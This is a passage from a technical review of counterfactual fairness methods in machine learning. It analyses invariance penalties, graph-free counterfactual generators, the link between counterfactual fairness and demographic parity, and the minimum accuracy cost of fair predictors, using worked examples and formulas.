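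$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \Big[ R^s(g \circ \Phi) + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R^s(w \cdot (g \circ \Phi)) \big\rVert^2 \Big] + \beta \mathcal{L}_c,$$

where R^s is the average prediction error in group s, g ∘ Φ is the predictor and 𝓛_c is the consistency penalty. The experiments use λ = 1.

The stability assumption holds only if there is no direct discrimination. If employers pay one group less for the same education, the relation between education and salary differs between groups, even though education is a cause of salary.

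The loss also gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. It therefore fits the predictor to an imaginary population with groups of equal size, as training on counterfactual labels does.

### Why the two aims conflict

Suppose S is exogenous and Z is a counterfactually fair representation.

1. Changing a person's S does not change the distribution of their Z. Since the background factors are also distributed alike in every group, Z has the same distribution in every group.
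2. Suppose Z is also invariant, so that the average outcome among people with Z = z is some m(z) in every group.
3. Each group's average outcome is then the average of m(Z) over the same distribution, so all groups have the same average outcome.

If two groups' average outcomes differ, no representation Z can be both fair and invariant. Invariance requires the groups to have the same average outcome at each value of Z. But if Z is fair, the gap between their average outcomes at each value of Z, averaged over Z, equals the overall gap, which is not zero.

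Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that invariance across environments is closely related to a fairness criterion called group sufficiency, which concerns outcomes among people with the same representation. Criteria of this kind generally clash with demographic parity when groups have different rates of the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same clash to argue against making representations look alike across environments. In their example, half the cases in one environment are positive and nine tenths in another. A classifier that gives both environments the same share of positive predictions, and is right in the first, must be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time in the second. (They put its accuracy at no more than 20 per cent, which appears to be a slip, since 60 per cent is possible.)

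The conflict arises, for example, when X₁ = S + U and Y = X₁ plus noise, where U is standard normal and half the people have S = 1. The table compares four predictors. The error column excludes the noise in Y, which no predictor can remove, and the last two columns give the derivative that the penalty squares.

| Predictor | Total effect | Squared error | Derivative, S = 0 | Derivative, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
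| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U + ½ | 0 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| U | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 for everyone | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The most accurate fair predictor is U + ½, which is too high by ½ for everyone with S = 0 and too low by ½ for everyone with S = 1. In the first group its error is E[(w(U + ½) − Y)²], whose derivative at w = 1 is 2E[½(U + ½)] = 0.5. In the second group the derivative is −0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty adds 0.25 to this predictor's loss, which doubles the amount by which its loss exceeds that of X₁. X₁ has zero penalty, even though changing a person's S changes its prediction by 1.

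The predictor U also incurs no penalty, although it is too low by 1 for everyone with S = 1. Rescaling predictions that average zero cannot correct a constant error, so the derivative is zero despite the error. As λ grows, the best fair predictor therefore moves from U + ½ towards U, which is less accurate and no fairer.

The result also depends on where the outcome scale has its zero. If the modeller first subtracts the overall average of ½ from Y, the best fair predictor becomes U, the corresponding unfair predictor becomes X₁ − ½, and the penalty is zero for both, so it has no effect. On the original scale the penalty works against the best fair predictor, even though subtracting ½ doesn't change the differences between people's outcomes.

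### Does the penalty remove the car?

In the salary example, race S affects education X₁, education affects salary Y, and salary affects the car X₂. If U has variance 1, the expected salary within each racial group, given only the car, is 0.75X₂ + 0.25S plus a constant. This relation differs between groups, which the stability assumption allows because the car does not affect salary.

The penalty, however, applies to the predictor as a whole. Given both education and car, the expected salary is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ in every group, because race influences salary only through education. This is also the most accurate predictor, so ordinary training finds it, and its penalty is zero. The predictor therefore still uses car, and the total effect is 1.

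CLAIRE's synthetic dataset has the same problem. It has four groups and three features: X₀, which S does not influence; X₁, which S influences; and X₂, which is an effect of Y. In each group, Y = X₀ + X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise. The two noise terms have the same standard deviation, which is 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 depending on the group. The best predictor is therefore (X₀ + X₁ + X₂)/2 in every group, so the penalty does not discourage using X₂.

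X₀ is the only observed feature a fair predictor could use on its own, but it fails the invariance condition because, among people with the same X₀, the average outcomes in the four groups are X₀, X₀ + 0.2, X₀ + 2 and X₀ + 6. X₀ causes Y, so it also violates the stability assumption if we apply that assumption to one variable at a time.

### CLAIRE's ablation

CLAIRE's designers compared the full method on synthetic data with three reduced versions: one without either penalty, one with only the invariance penalty, and one with only the consistency penalty. They report that the generated counterfactuals and the invariance penalty both improved fairness, but they show the results only in a chart and give no numbers in the text.

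The penalty is unlikely to have improved fairness through the mechanism that motivated it, because an accurate predictor that uses X₂ already satisfies the invariance in this dataset. Shrinkage may explain the improvement. A predictor that outputs zero for everyone incurs no invariance penalty and is perfectly fair, so a strong penalty may reduce the total effect by pulling predictions towards zero.

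"Learning counterfactually fair predictors without a known causal graph" also varies the penalty weight λ from 0.01 to 100 on the law-school data. Larger values gave fairer predictions, which the paper attributes to the removal of more features with unstable relations to the outcome, though this may also lose useful information. But in the causal model that the paper treats as true for this dataset, college grades and exam scores do not cause first-year grades. Race and an unobserved factor, knowledge, influence all three. A penalty that removed every non-causal feature would therefore remove both available features. Predictions would then become fairer because they contained less information about anyone, as they would under shrinkage.

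The study does not test whether raising λ or raising β, the weight on the consistency penalty, gives more fairness for the same loss of accuracy. Without that comparison, a modeller has no evidence that the second penalty is worth including.

### Known weaknesses

Invariant risk minimisation can fail even at its original purpose. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification model in which only some features have a stable relation to the label. It proves that, in the linear case, the method reliably removes the unstable features only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise some predictor uses unstable features, satisfies the invariance condition exactly and has a lower training error than the best stable predictor. The method could therefore remove only one unstable feature when the sensitive attribute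 is sex with two recorded values, and two with the three racial groups in CLAIRE's law-school and Adult experiments.

More groups do not always help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses two binary signals to predict a binary outcome. The first matches the outcome 90 per cent of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 75 per cent in the other. A predictor trained with a very strong penalty relied more on the second signal than one trained in the ordinary way. When the second signal matched only 10 per cent of the time, the penalised predictor's loss was 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor that used only the first signal. Adding more training environments like the first two did not change the result.

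This happens because the simplified test checks only whether one multiplier suits every environment. That is much weaker than checking whether the average outcome at each value of the representation is the same across environments, so some predictors pass the first check and fail the second.

Sampling error is also a problem, because no predictor is exactly invariant in a finite sample. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, changing the match rates by half a percentage point or less made the strictest version of the method predict zero for everyone. This matters for fairness because minority groups are often small, so their sampling error is larger. Kamath and colleagues also know of no principled way to choose λ.

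*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse. In three classification experiments, one version of the penalised method had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, which is the loss from assigning every case a probability of one half. A different optimisation procedure avoided the full collapse, but in one experiment its loss was still 0.47, against 0.29 for the paper's own alternative and 0.24 for an ideal predictor.

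Creager and colleagues cite a comparison across image classification tasks in which neither this method nor other invariant learning methods consistently outperformed ordinary training in new environments. That finding matters less for fairness, because the groups at deployment are usually the groups in the training data. The evidence that the penalty can leave in features it should remove is more relevant.

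Later methods address some of these problems without resolving the conflict. Several representations can be invariant at once, and *FAIRM* (2024) chooses the one that predicts best. It also requires the average squared prediction to be the same in every environment. This rules out X₁ in the example with X₁ = S + U, where the average is 1 for people with S = 0 and 2 for people with S = 1. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) instead balances keeping all the information about the outcome against making the representation independent of S. It combines these two aims in a weighted average, so the modeller has to choose the balance explicitly.

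### When the penalty can help

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same average outcome. In the car insurance example, suppose X = S + U and Y = U, so race has no influence on accidents. The invariance condition then favours the fair predictor U, which is invariant, over a predictor based on X alone. The latter is not invariant because, among drivers with the same X, those with S = 1 have fewer accidents.

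The simplified penalty can still miss the unfairness. The unaware regression 0.8(X − 0.5) has a total effect of 0.8, but the derivative used in the penalty is zero in both groups. If accident rates averaged 1 instead of 0, the derivatives would be −0.8 and +0.8. The modeller could fix this by also penalising the average error in each group, but that extra term would penalise every fair predictor when average outcomes differ between groups.

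Selection into the data can also make invariance useful. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider a bank whose records cover only people who chose it, partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. This selection changes who appears in the data, but not how likely someone with given finances is to repay. They prove that a predictor is then counterfactually fair exactly when it is calibrated, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in every group. This is the invariance condition applied to the prediction itself. The proof assumes that S and the outcome do not influence each other and that no effects happen to cancel out.

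In a test on the Adult data with a simulated sensitive attribute, a counterfactually fair predictor had a calibration gap between groups of only 0.004 under one kind of selection bias. The gap was 0.82 when the bias came from errors in recording one group's outcomes, so an invariance penalty would have heavily penalized the fair predictor.

A modeller would therefore need to know how the bias arose before adding the penalty, which is part of the causal knowledge CLAIRE is meant to do without. The same selection also causes errors in CLAIRE's generator. Even if nothing causes S, selection associates it with the background factors among the bank's customers, as it did among the law-school applicants. An embedding made independent of S then gives the wrong counterfactuals, and the consistency penalty trains the predictor using them.

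## Do these methods guarantee more than demographic parity?

Demographic parity compares only the groups' predictions, so anyone with a set of records can check it without a causal model or a counterfactual generator. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, a modeller could skip the generator and enforce parity directly.

### Counterfactual fairness implies parity when S is exogenous

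Take a counterfactually fair predictor and the group of people with S = s.

1. For every record x in the group, the prediction has the same distribution in the actual world as it would with S set to s′. Averaging over the group's records gives

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s} = y \mid S = s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'} = y \mid S = s).$$

2. Setting S to the value it already has changes nothing, so the left side is the actual distribution of predictions in group s.
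3. With S set to s′, the prediction depends only on the background factors U, plus any random noise in the predictor. Since S is exogenous, U has the same distribution in both groups. The right side is therefore the distribution of predictions among people who actually have S = s′.

The two groups' predictions have the same distribution, which is parity.

Only step 3 uses exogeneity, and the result fails without that assumption. In the earlier example where family wealth differs between the groups, the predictor X − S equals U, so it is counterfactually fair, but its average differs by 1 between the groups. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) raises the same problem for photographs, where the sensitive attribute is a visible characteristic that other attributes can influence.

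The proof also assumes that the predictor is counterfactually fair, and a predictor that averages over U can fail to be. In the pass/fail example, U is uniform between 0 and 2, and people pass when U + 0.5S exceeds 1. Suppose the prediction for each person is the average U given their record. When S = 0, half the group gets 0.5 and half gets 1.5. When S = 1, a quarter gets 0.25 and the rest get 1.25. The predictor fails parity, so it cannot be counterfactually fair, even though S does not affect U. Kusner and colleagues noted in an appendix to the original proposal that parity need not follow when the record leaves U uncertain.

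### Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness

The shift and mirror models produce identical data, and X − S satisfies demographic parity under both, but it is counterfactually fair only under the shift model.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a university that must admit men and women at the same rate. The university can comply by admitting the women who faced few barriers and rejecting those who faced more.

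Silva's model covers the cases in between by giving each person two error terms with correlation ρ. X − S satisfies demographic parity for every ρ, but its total effect is 0 when ρ = 1, 0.8 when ρ = 0.5, 1.1 when ρ = 0 and 1.6 when ρ = −1.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves more generally that no set of independences in the data limits how often a person's outcome would change with S, even when the outcome is a yes or a no. Knowing the approval rate can give a limit. If a lender approves 10 per cent of each group and S is exogenous, at most 20 per cent of people could get a different decision with a different S, because at most 10 per cent would lose their approval and at most 10 per cent would gain one. At an approval rate of 50 per cent, the limit is 100 per cent.

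Under strong enough assumptions, demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. For example, if X = S + U and the predictor is a weighted sum of X and S, it satisfies parity only if it depends on X − S alone, which is U. Silva comments that this result comes from the causal assumptions.

Whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness also depends on the form of the predictor. Suppose two test scores are X₁ = S + U₁ and X₂ = S + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent and standard normal. A predictor that uses X₁ for people with S = 0 and X₂ − 1 for people with S = 1 satisfies parity. But someone with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0 would get a prediction of 1 if S = 0 and 0 if S = 1.

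### The dispute between Rosenblatt and Witter and Silva

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are in effect the same. Their argument has two premises:

- Latent variables are independent of S. By definition nothing in the model causes them, and in every causal model Rosenblatt and Witter know of, nothing causes S either.
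- Someone who has only a predictor, and no causal model, may choose the causal model and the method of estimating the latent variables.

Counterfactual fairness implies parity by the first premise. For the other direction, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, declare its output to be the latent variable U, and define a new predictor that returns U. Parity makes U independent of S, as the first premise requires, and changing S does not change the new predictor's output because S is not one of its inputs. They conclude that a trivial modification makes any predictor with parity counterfactually fair.

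Silva rejects the second premise. Independence from S does not make a number computed from X and S a background factor. A background factor must help produce X and stay the same for a person when S changes, and the construction gives no reason to believe that the number meets these conditions. Silva calls this mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. Silva also treats the first premise as a special case, since S need not be exogenous.

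Both claims are true in some form. For any predictor that satisfies parity, some causal model fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. One such model first draws the prediction from the distribution that all groups share, then draws the features from those of real people with that prediction and that S. Changing S then changes the features but never the prediction. But if the prediction depends on the record at all, another model fits the data equally well and makes the predictor unfair, for example one in which a person's features under S = 0 are independent of their features under S = 1.

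So the dispute is about whether the modeller may pick the causal model to suit the predictor. Silva seems clearly right that they may not, because a rejected applicant wants to know what would have happened in the real world, not in one the modeller imagined for convenience. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites Rosenblatt and Witter for the equivalence claim when rejecting counterfactual fairness as a criterion.

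Rosenblatt and Witter also tested predictors on the law-school data for differences between four groups defined by race and sex. They found no significant difference in predictions from the Level 2 model, which infers a student's knowledge (p = 0.95), but a highly significant one in predictions from the Level 3 model, which uses residuals (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). If race and sex are exogenous, the Level 3 result means that the residuals are not the background factors the model takes them to be. As Silva roughly argues in reply, this is evidence against this particular causal model, not against the definition of counterfactual fairness.

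They also propose that a fair predictor should preserve the order of people within each group. One of their two simple methods does this by finding a person's rank among the predictions for their own group, then giving them the value at that rank in the whole population. This produces parity without a causal model. But under the mirror model, people with S = 1 and the highest X have the lowest U, so a predictor based on U has to reverse the order in that group. Preserving order in effect assumes that the shift pairing is right.

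### Parity among people with the same latent variable

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove a different equivalence in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, and it does hold under their model. In this model, a latent variable V, such as a student's ability, is independent of S. V, S and random noise produce the features X, and X affects the outcome. They also assume that V can be computed exactly from X and S.

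Their counterfactuals differ from the ones used so far. The standard calculation keeps all of a person's background factors, including the noise. Generali Lince and colleagues keep V but draw the noise again, on the grounds that noise represents passing disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour who affects a student's homework. The equivalence then takes three steps:

1. A person's record determines their V; call its value v.
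2. Their counterfactual features under S = s′ are a random draw from the features of people with V = v and S = s′.
3. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires the predictions for people with V = v to have the same distribution in every group.

This is parity conditional on V. It implies ordinary parity, because V has the same distribution in every group, but it is stricter.

A simulation shows that a method can satisfy ordinary parity and still treat groups differently at the same V. V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the only other feature is V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other. The outcome is almost equal to this feature. Ordinary parity pairs the highest values in both groups, so it pairs people with high V in one group with people with low V in the other. Generali Lince and colleagues measured unfairness by the squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions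 at the same V. It was 0.33 for an unconstrained predictor, 0.083 for a method that enforced only ordinary parity and 0.0005 for their own method, although both fairness methods satisfied ordinary parity almost perfectly.

How much conditional parity guarantees to an individual depends on how much of the person V captures. If V and S determine the features completely, there is no noise to redraw, and conditional parity is strict counterfactual fairness. If V is the same for everyone, a person's counterfactual is a random member of the other group, and conditional parity is demographic parity. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) treats how much the factual and counterfactual worlds share as a modelling choice, ranging from nothing to everything. Structural causal models set it to the maximum by definition.

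A predictor can satisfy conditional parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose the records include V and X₁ = S + V + ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The predictor V + (1 − 2S)ε satisfies conditional parity because ε and −ε have the same distribution. But if a person keeps their ε when S changes, their prediction changes by 2|ε|, which is about 1.6 on average.

The law-school data gave a similar result. Generali Lince and colleagues took the latent variable and the counterfactuals from the method of Zhou and colleagues, which keeps all the background factors. Their own predictor had a conditional parity distance of 0.001 and no measurable gap in ordinary parity, but its total effect was 0.148, compared with 0.136 for the unconstrained predictor. This is a harsh test, because the latent variable was clustered, which breaks one of their assumptions. Still, their predictor looked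 almost perfectly fair when the noise was redrawn, but was no fairer than the unconstrained predictor under the standard calculation.

The result also depends on finding the right V. A V estimated with an ordinary variational autoencoder still contained information about race, and the correction left about 70 per cent of the original gap in parity. An MMD penalty that pushed V towards independence from race reduced the remaining gap to 1 per cent. CLAIRE-M uses the same kind of penalty, and Silva's objection applies to both.

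### What the graph-free methods guarantee

Let T be a generator that turns the record x of a person with S = 0 into a counterfactual record T(x) with S = 1. Suppose the generated records have the same distribution as the real records with S = 1, and the consistency penalty is zero, so the predictor gives x and T(x) the same prediction. Then the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, which is demographic parity.

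This argument works for any pairing that reproduces the other group's distribution. The mirror pairing would do as well as the shift pairing, and so would any of the rotations that arise with several features. If T* is the true pairing, the predictor's real total effect for people with S = 0 is

$$\mathbb{E}\big|f(T(X), 1) - f(T^*(X), 1)\big|,$$

the average difference between the predictions for the generated and true counterfactuals. No dataset contains T*(X), so nobody can calculate this number.

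GCFN comes closer to guaranteeing demographic parity than CLAIRE does. GCFN's discriminator pushes the generated mediators towards the distribution of real mediators among people with the same covariates. With a perfect generator and a zero penalty, GCFN would therefore give parity among people with the same covariates. This is demographic parity only if the covariates have the same distribution in every group. CLAIRE's loss has no such comparison with real records, and its cosine penalty does not force the predictions to match.

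Errors of this kind can show up in the data. In the earlier example with two features that are correlated only in the group with S = 1, mapping each feature separately leaves every record unchanged, so the generated records show no total effect of S on a predictor that adds the two features. But 13 per cent of people with S = 1 have a sum above 2, against 8 per cent of people with S = 0. A lender that approved sums above 2 would fail parity, so if S is exogenous, the predictor is not counterfactually fair and the generator is wrong. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) states, for a well-known dataset on sex and university admissions, that a valid test for parity is also a valid test for counterfactual fairness if there are no hidden common causes. Such a test can reject counterfactual fairness but cannot confirm it, because a predictor trained on the mirror pairing in a shift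 world would pass without being counterfactually fair.

### What a user can truthfully claim

Suppose a lender uses one of these methods to train a predictor, with race as S. It can measure the gap between the groups' scores on held-out records and report it with the sampling error. This result needs no causal assumptions, but it applies only to people like those in the records, so a lender that tested only on past borrowers should say so.

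If the lender also assumes that race is exogenous, it could conclude from a clear failure of parity that the predictor is not counterfactually fair, but passing would not show that it is. For yes-or-no decisions, the lender could use the approval rate to put an upper bound on how many people's decisions might depend on race, though the bound is useful only when it approves very few people or nearly everyone.

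A low total effect on generated records shows only that the predictor treats people alike when the generator has paired them. If a lender tells an applicant that they would have received the same score had they been of another race, it has to add that this holds if the generator's pairing is right, and explain why it believes so. For a pairing based on one exam score, the lender could argue that the score rises with knowledge in every group. It is hard to see how it could justify a neural network's pairing of people across 121 features.

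## How much accuracy must a counterfactually fair predictor give up?

If S influences the outcome, a counterfactually fair predictor has to ignore that influence, so it will usually predict the recorded outcomes less accurately than it otherwise could. Zhou and colleagues worked out the smallest possible loss. As in their proof about training on counterfactual records, they assume that S is independent of U and that a person's X and S determine their U exactly. Each person then has exactly one counterfactual record for each other value of S. The rest of the causal graph does not matter. The family wealth example violates the first assumption, and the pass/fail test violates the second.

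### The best fair predictor

Let f*(x, s) be the most accurate unrestricted predictor, which is the average outcome among people with X = x and S = s. The most accurate fair predictor averages f* for the person and for their counterfactual, weighted by the groups' shares of the population:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x, s) = P(S = s)\, f^*(x, s) + P(S = s')\, f^*(x', s').$$

For example, let X = S + U and Y = X + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the groups are the same size. The unrestricted predictor is f* = X. A person with S = 0 and X = 0.5 would have X = 1.5 if S were 1, so the fair prediction is the average, 1.0, instead of 0.5. A person with S = 1 and X = 1.5 also gets 1.0. In general, the fair prediction is U + ½.

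The proof considers one value of U at a time.

1. Take everyone with U = u. Because S is independent of U, the groups have the same shares among these people as in the whole population.
2. Everyone in this set who belongs to the same group has the same record, and the two groups' records are each other's counterfactuals. A fair predictor must give both records the same number. Fairness does not link people with different values of U, so we can choose this number separately for each u.
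3. The number with the smallest average squared error for a set of people is their average outcome. Here that is the average of the two groups' expected outcomes, weighted by their shares, which is the formula above. The same number minimises cross-entropy when the outcome is yes or no.

The best fair prediction is therefore the expected outcome given U. A predictor trained on U alone, as Kusner and colleagues proposed, would reach the same optimum with enough data. The formula's advantage is that a modeller can apply it to an existing unfair predictor.

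### The plug-in method

Zhou and colleagues turn the formula into a method that needs no retraining. For each new person, it generates a counterfactual record, runs the existing predictor on the original and counterfactual records, and takes the weighted average of the two predictions.

If the counterfactuals are correct, averaging a predictor's outputs for a person's actual and counterfactual records makes any predictor counterfactually fair, even an inaccurate one. The person and their counterfactual have the same two records, so they get the same average. The software needs to know each person's S when it makes the prediction.

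The weights affect only accuracy. If the group with S = 1 makes up 10 per cent of the population in the example, weighting the two predictions equally would still be fair, but it would raise the mean squared error by 0.25. The correct weights would raise it by only 0.09.

### The minimum cost

For squared error, the best fair predictor's error exceeds the unrestricted predictor's by

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)\; \mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, S = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, S = 0]\big)^2\Big].$$

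The inner brackets contain the gap between the groups' expected outcomes at the same U. If p is the share of people with S = 1, Var(S) is p(1 − p). The formula follows from the weighted average, which moves the prediction by 1 − p times the gap for someone with S = 1 and by p times the gap for someone with S = 0. The average squared change is the squared gap times p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

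In the example, the gap is 1 for everyone and Var(S) is 0.25, so the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.25, the lowest any counterfactually fair predictor can achieve.

The average added squared error is highest when the two groups are the same size. When they differ in size, most of the added error falls on the smaller group. If 10 per cent of people have S = 1, their predictions move by 0.9 and everyone else's by 0.1. The added squared error is 0.81 for the minority and 0.01 for the majority. Reporting only the average of 0.09 could therefore hide a large loss of accuracy for the minority.

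The minimum increase in cross-entropy loss is I(S; Y | U), the information that S carries about the outcome Y once U is known. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the best probabilities for a person and their counterfactual are 0.7 and 0.3. The fair prediction is 0.5 for both, which raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.69 and lowers the share of correct yes-or-no predictions from 70 per cent to 50. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the fair prediction is 0.8 and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.50, but the share of correct predictions stays at 80 per cent because both people still get a "yes".

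A counterfactually fair predictor gives up no accuracy if S does not influence the outcome. In the car insurance example, the fair predictor X − S predicts accidents exactly, while a predictor without access to race would have a mean squared error of 0.2.

The formula gives the difference in error between two predictors that use the same features, so better data can still reduce the error of both. If a new feature that S does not influence explained half the noise in the example, the fair predictor's error would fall to 0.75, below the unrestricted predictor's original error of 1. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. Fairness in that work usually means similar error rates across groups, but the same approach could help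 with counterfactual fairness.

### Paying for part of the fairness

Mixing the two predictors gives partial fairness. A mixture that closes a fraction c of the gap between each person's prediction and their counterfactual's adds c² times as much error as closing the whole gap. In the example, closing the whole gap adds 0.25 to the error, and closing 90 per cent of it adds 0.2025. Closing the first tenth of the gap therefore accounts for 1 per cent of the full increase in error, and closing the last tenth accounts for 19 per cent.

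Generali Lince and colleagues prove that such mixtures are the best compromise under their own criterion, parity among people with the same value of the latent variable V.

Their model also relaxes Zhou and colleagues' second assumption, since many different records can share the same V. The best fair prediction then takes three steps:

1. Compute the unrestricted prediction for the person.
2. Find its rank among the predictions for people with the same V and the same S.
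3. Average the predictions at that rank across the groups, weighted by group size.

Unlike a predictor based on V alone, this keeps some information about how a person compares with others of the same ability in their own group. In a test on the law-school data, with race as S and V estimated from a causal model, its root-mean-square error was 5.4 per cent above that of the unrestricted predictor, compared with 8.6 per cent for predicting from V alone.

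Estimating the fair predictor also adds error, because few people in each group share the same V. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases their assumptions allow, the mean squared distance from the best fair predictor shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records. In those cases, reducing it tenfold would take at least a thousand times as many records.

### When the counterfactuals are estimates

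The plug-in method is exactly fair only if the counterfactuals are correct. When every generated record is within ε of the true one, Zhou and colleagues bound the method's total effect by Lε, where L is the predictor's smoothness constant.

We can see why by comparing the calculation for a person with the one for their true counterfactual. Both average a prediction for S = 0 and one for S = 1. For each value of S, one calculation uses the true record and the other uses a generated version of it. These two predictions differ by at most Lε, so the weighted averages also differ by at most Lε.

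If the predictor is otherwise optimal, its mean squared error exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)\,\big(L^2\varepsilon^2 + 2L\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_U|\text{gap}|\big).$$

For cross-entropy the excess is at most Lε, where L now limits changes in the log-odds.

In the example, L is 1. Suppose the generator overestimates the effect of S and changes X by 1.1 instead of 1. The person with S = 0 and X = 0.5 then gets a prediction of 1.05, and their true counterfactual gets 0.95. The total effect is 0.1 and the mean squared error is 1.3025, and each equals its bound.

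If the generator underestimates the effect and changes X by only 0.9, the total effect is again 0.1, but the mean squared error is 1.2025, which is lower than the error of the best fair predictor because S still influences the predictions. A generator that copied X would bring the error back to 1 and leave the total effect at 1. In both cases the predictor would look perfectly fair on the generated records, since the software would average the same pair of predictions for a record and its generated counterfactual. A surprisingly small loss of accuracy can therefore be a sign of bad counterfactuals.

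The bounds also depend on the generator's largest error for any person. If the true model is the mirror model and the generator has learned the shift model, the error for each person is 2|U|. This has no upper limit when U is normally distributed, so the bounds guarantee nothing.

### Zhou and colleagues' tests

The synthetic tests use four tasks in which both assumptions hold. In two regression tasks, X = S + U, and Y is either X + U or X³ + U, plus noise with variance 1. With groups of equal size, the formula gives a minimum increase in mean squared error of 0.25 for the linear task. In the cubic task, changing S from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 1 + 3U + 3U², and the minimum increase is 10.75. The other two tasks are classification versions of these.

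With the true counterfactuals, three methods were exactly fair: the plug-in method, a predictor based on U alone, and one based on U and the average of the actual and counterfactual features. The plug-in method had the lowest error of the three, and ordinary training had even lower error, as the theory predicts. The results appear only in charts, without error bars.

Since the best fair prediction depends only on U, the plug-in method's advantage over the predictor based on U must come from lower estimation error. The main tests used nearest-neighbour predictors, which by default average the outcomes of the five most similar training records. In the linear task with equal groups, averaging five outcomes with the same U but mixed values of S adds about 0.25 to the error. The plug-in method combines two five-outcome averages, one for each group, which adds only about 0.1. This advantage would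 shrink with more neighbours and more data.

Zhou and colleagues then added random noise to the counterfactuals and to U. All the methods became less fair and less accurate, but the plug-in method remained the best at every noise level. When they added a small constant error instead, the other two methods were fairer than the plug-in method. A constant error in U is the same for a person and their counterfactual, so a predictor based on U still gives them the same prediction. The plug-in method applies the error to a different record in each world, so the two averages can differ.

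These tests cover generators that are imprecise but roughly right, not ones that have learned the wrong pairing, such as the mirror pairing.

To find out what else caused the errors, Zhou and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with the exact formula for f*. The plug-in method then performed much better with noisy counterfactuals. They attribute the difference to the trained predictor's poor performance on generated records, so they also train on such records.

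They tested this enlarged training data on simulated law-school records, with gender as S and first-year grades as the outcome. They fitted a variational autoencoder to the real records and used it to generate simulated students and their true counterfactuals. The methods estimated their own counterfactuals. They used the true ones only to measure the total effect.

The plug-in method with the enlarged training data was fairer and more accurate than the two methods based on U. It also beat the plug-in method without the extra data. It still had the lowest error at any given total effect when each method's predictions were mixed with those of an ordinarily trained model. A similar test on simulated Adult data gave the same pattern.

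This is good evidence that the extra data help when the generator is close to the truth. But the law-school experiment has two advantages that real records lack. The simulator draws S and U independently, so exogeneity holds by construction, and the neural network predictor was chosen to resemble the simulator.

### What the cost looks like in numbers

Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, 2026) report results from an independent test of the plug-in method with linear predictors. They took the counterfactuals from causal models they had specified or fitted, so the total effect is zero by construction.

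| Task | Sensitive attribute | Total effect before | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression (mean squared error) | simulated | 1.219 | 0.377 | 0.826 |
| Law-school grades (mean squared error) | race | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| Synthetic classification, 10 classes (accuracy) | simulated | 0.543 | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| Professions from biographies, 28 classes (accuracy) | gender | 0.094 | 80.1% | 79.5% |

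The loss in accuracy ranges from less than one percentage point to sixteen, and larger losses go with larger total effects. The law-school figures also fit the formula. Both the causal model and the predictor are linear, so the gap is 0.723 for everyone. An increase of 0.07 in the error then implies a Var(S) of about 0.13, or a minority of about 16 per cent.

The loss of accuracy on the law-school data also shows in the prediction intervals, whose average width had to increase from 2.85 to 2.96 grade units to contain a student's actual grade 90 per cent of the time.

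In the synthetic classification task, a predictor based on U alone had an accuracy of 58.9 per cent, slightly higher than the plug-in method's. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns cross-entropy and assumes that the unrestricted predictor is optimal, whereas a linear predictor may not be.

### Accuracy at predicting what?

All these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes. Suppose a manager's rating is X = S + U, where U is the quality of a person's work and S adds one point for members of one group, and salary is Y = X + noise. The fair predictor's error is 1.25 and the unrestricted predictor's is 1. If an unbiased employer would have paid everyone U + ½ plus noise, the fair predictor's error against those salaries would be 1 and the unrestricted predictor's would be 1.25.

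If the unbiased employer would instead have given everyone the extra point, the fair predictor would be ½ too low for everyone and have an error of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the unrestricted predictor. The fair predictor has the lower error in both cases, but it averages the two groups' treatment, weighted by group size, and that average may not be how anyone should have been treated.

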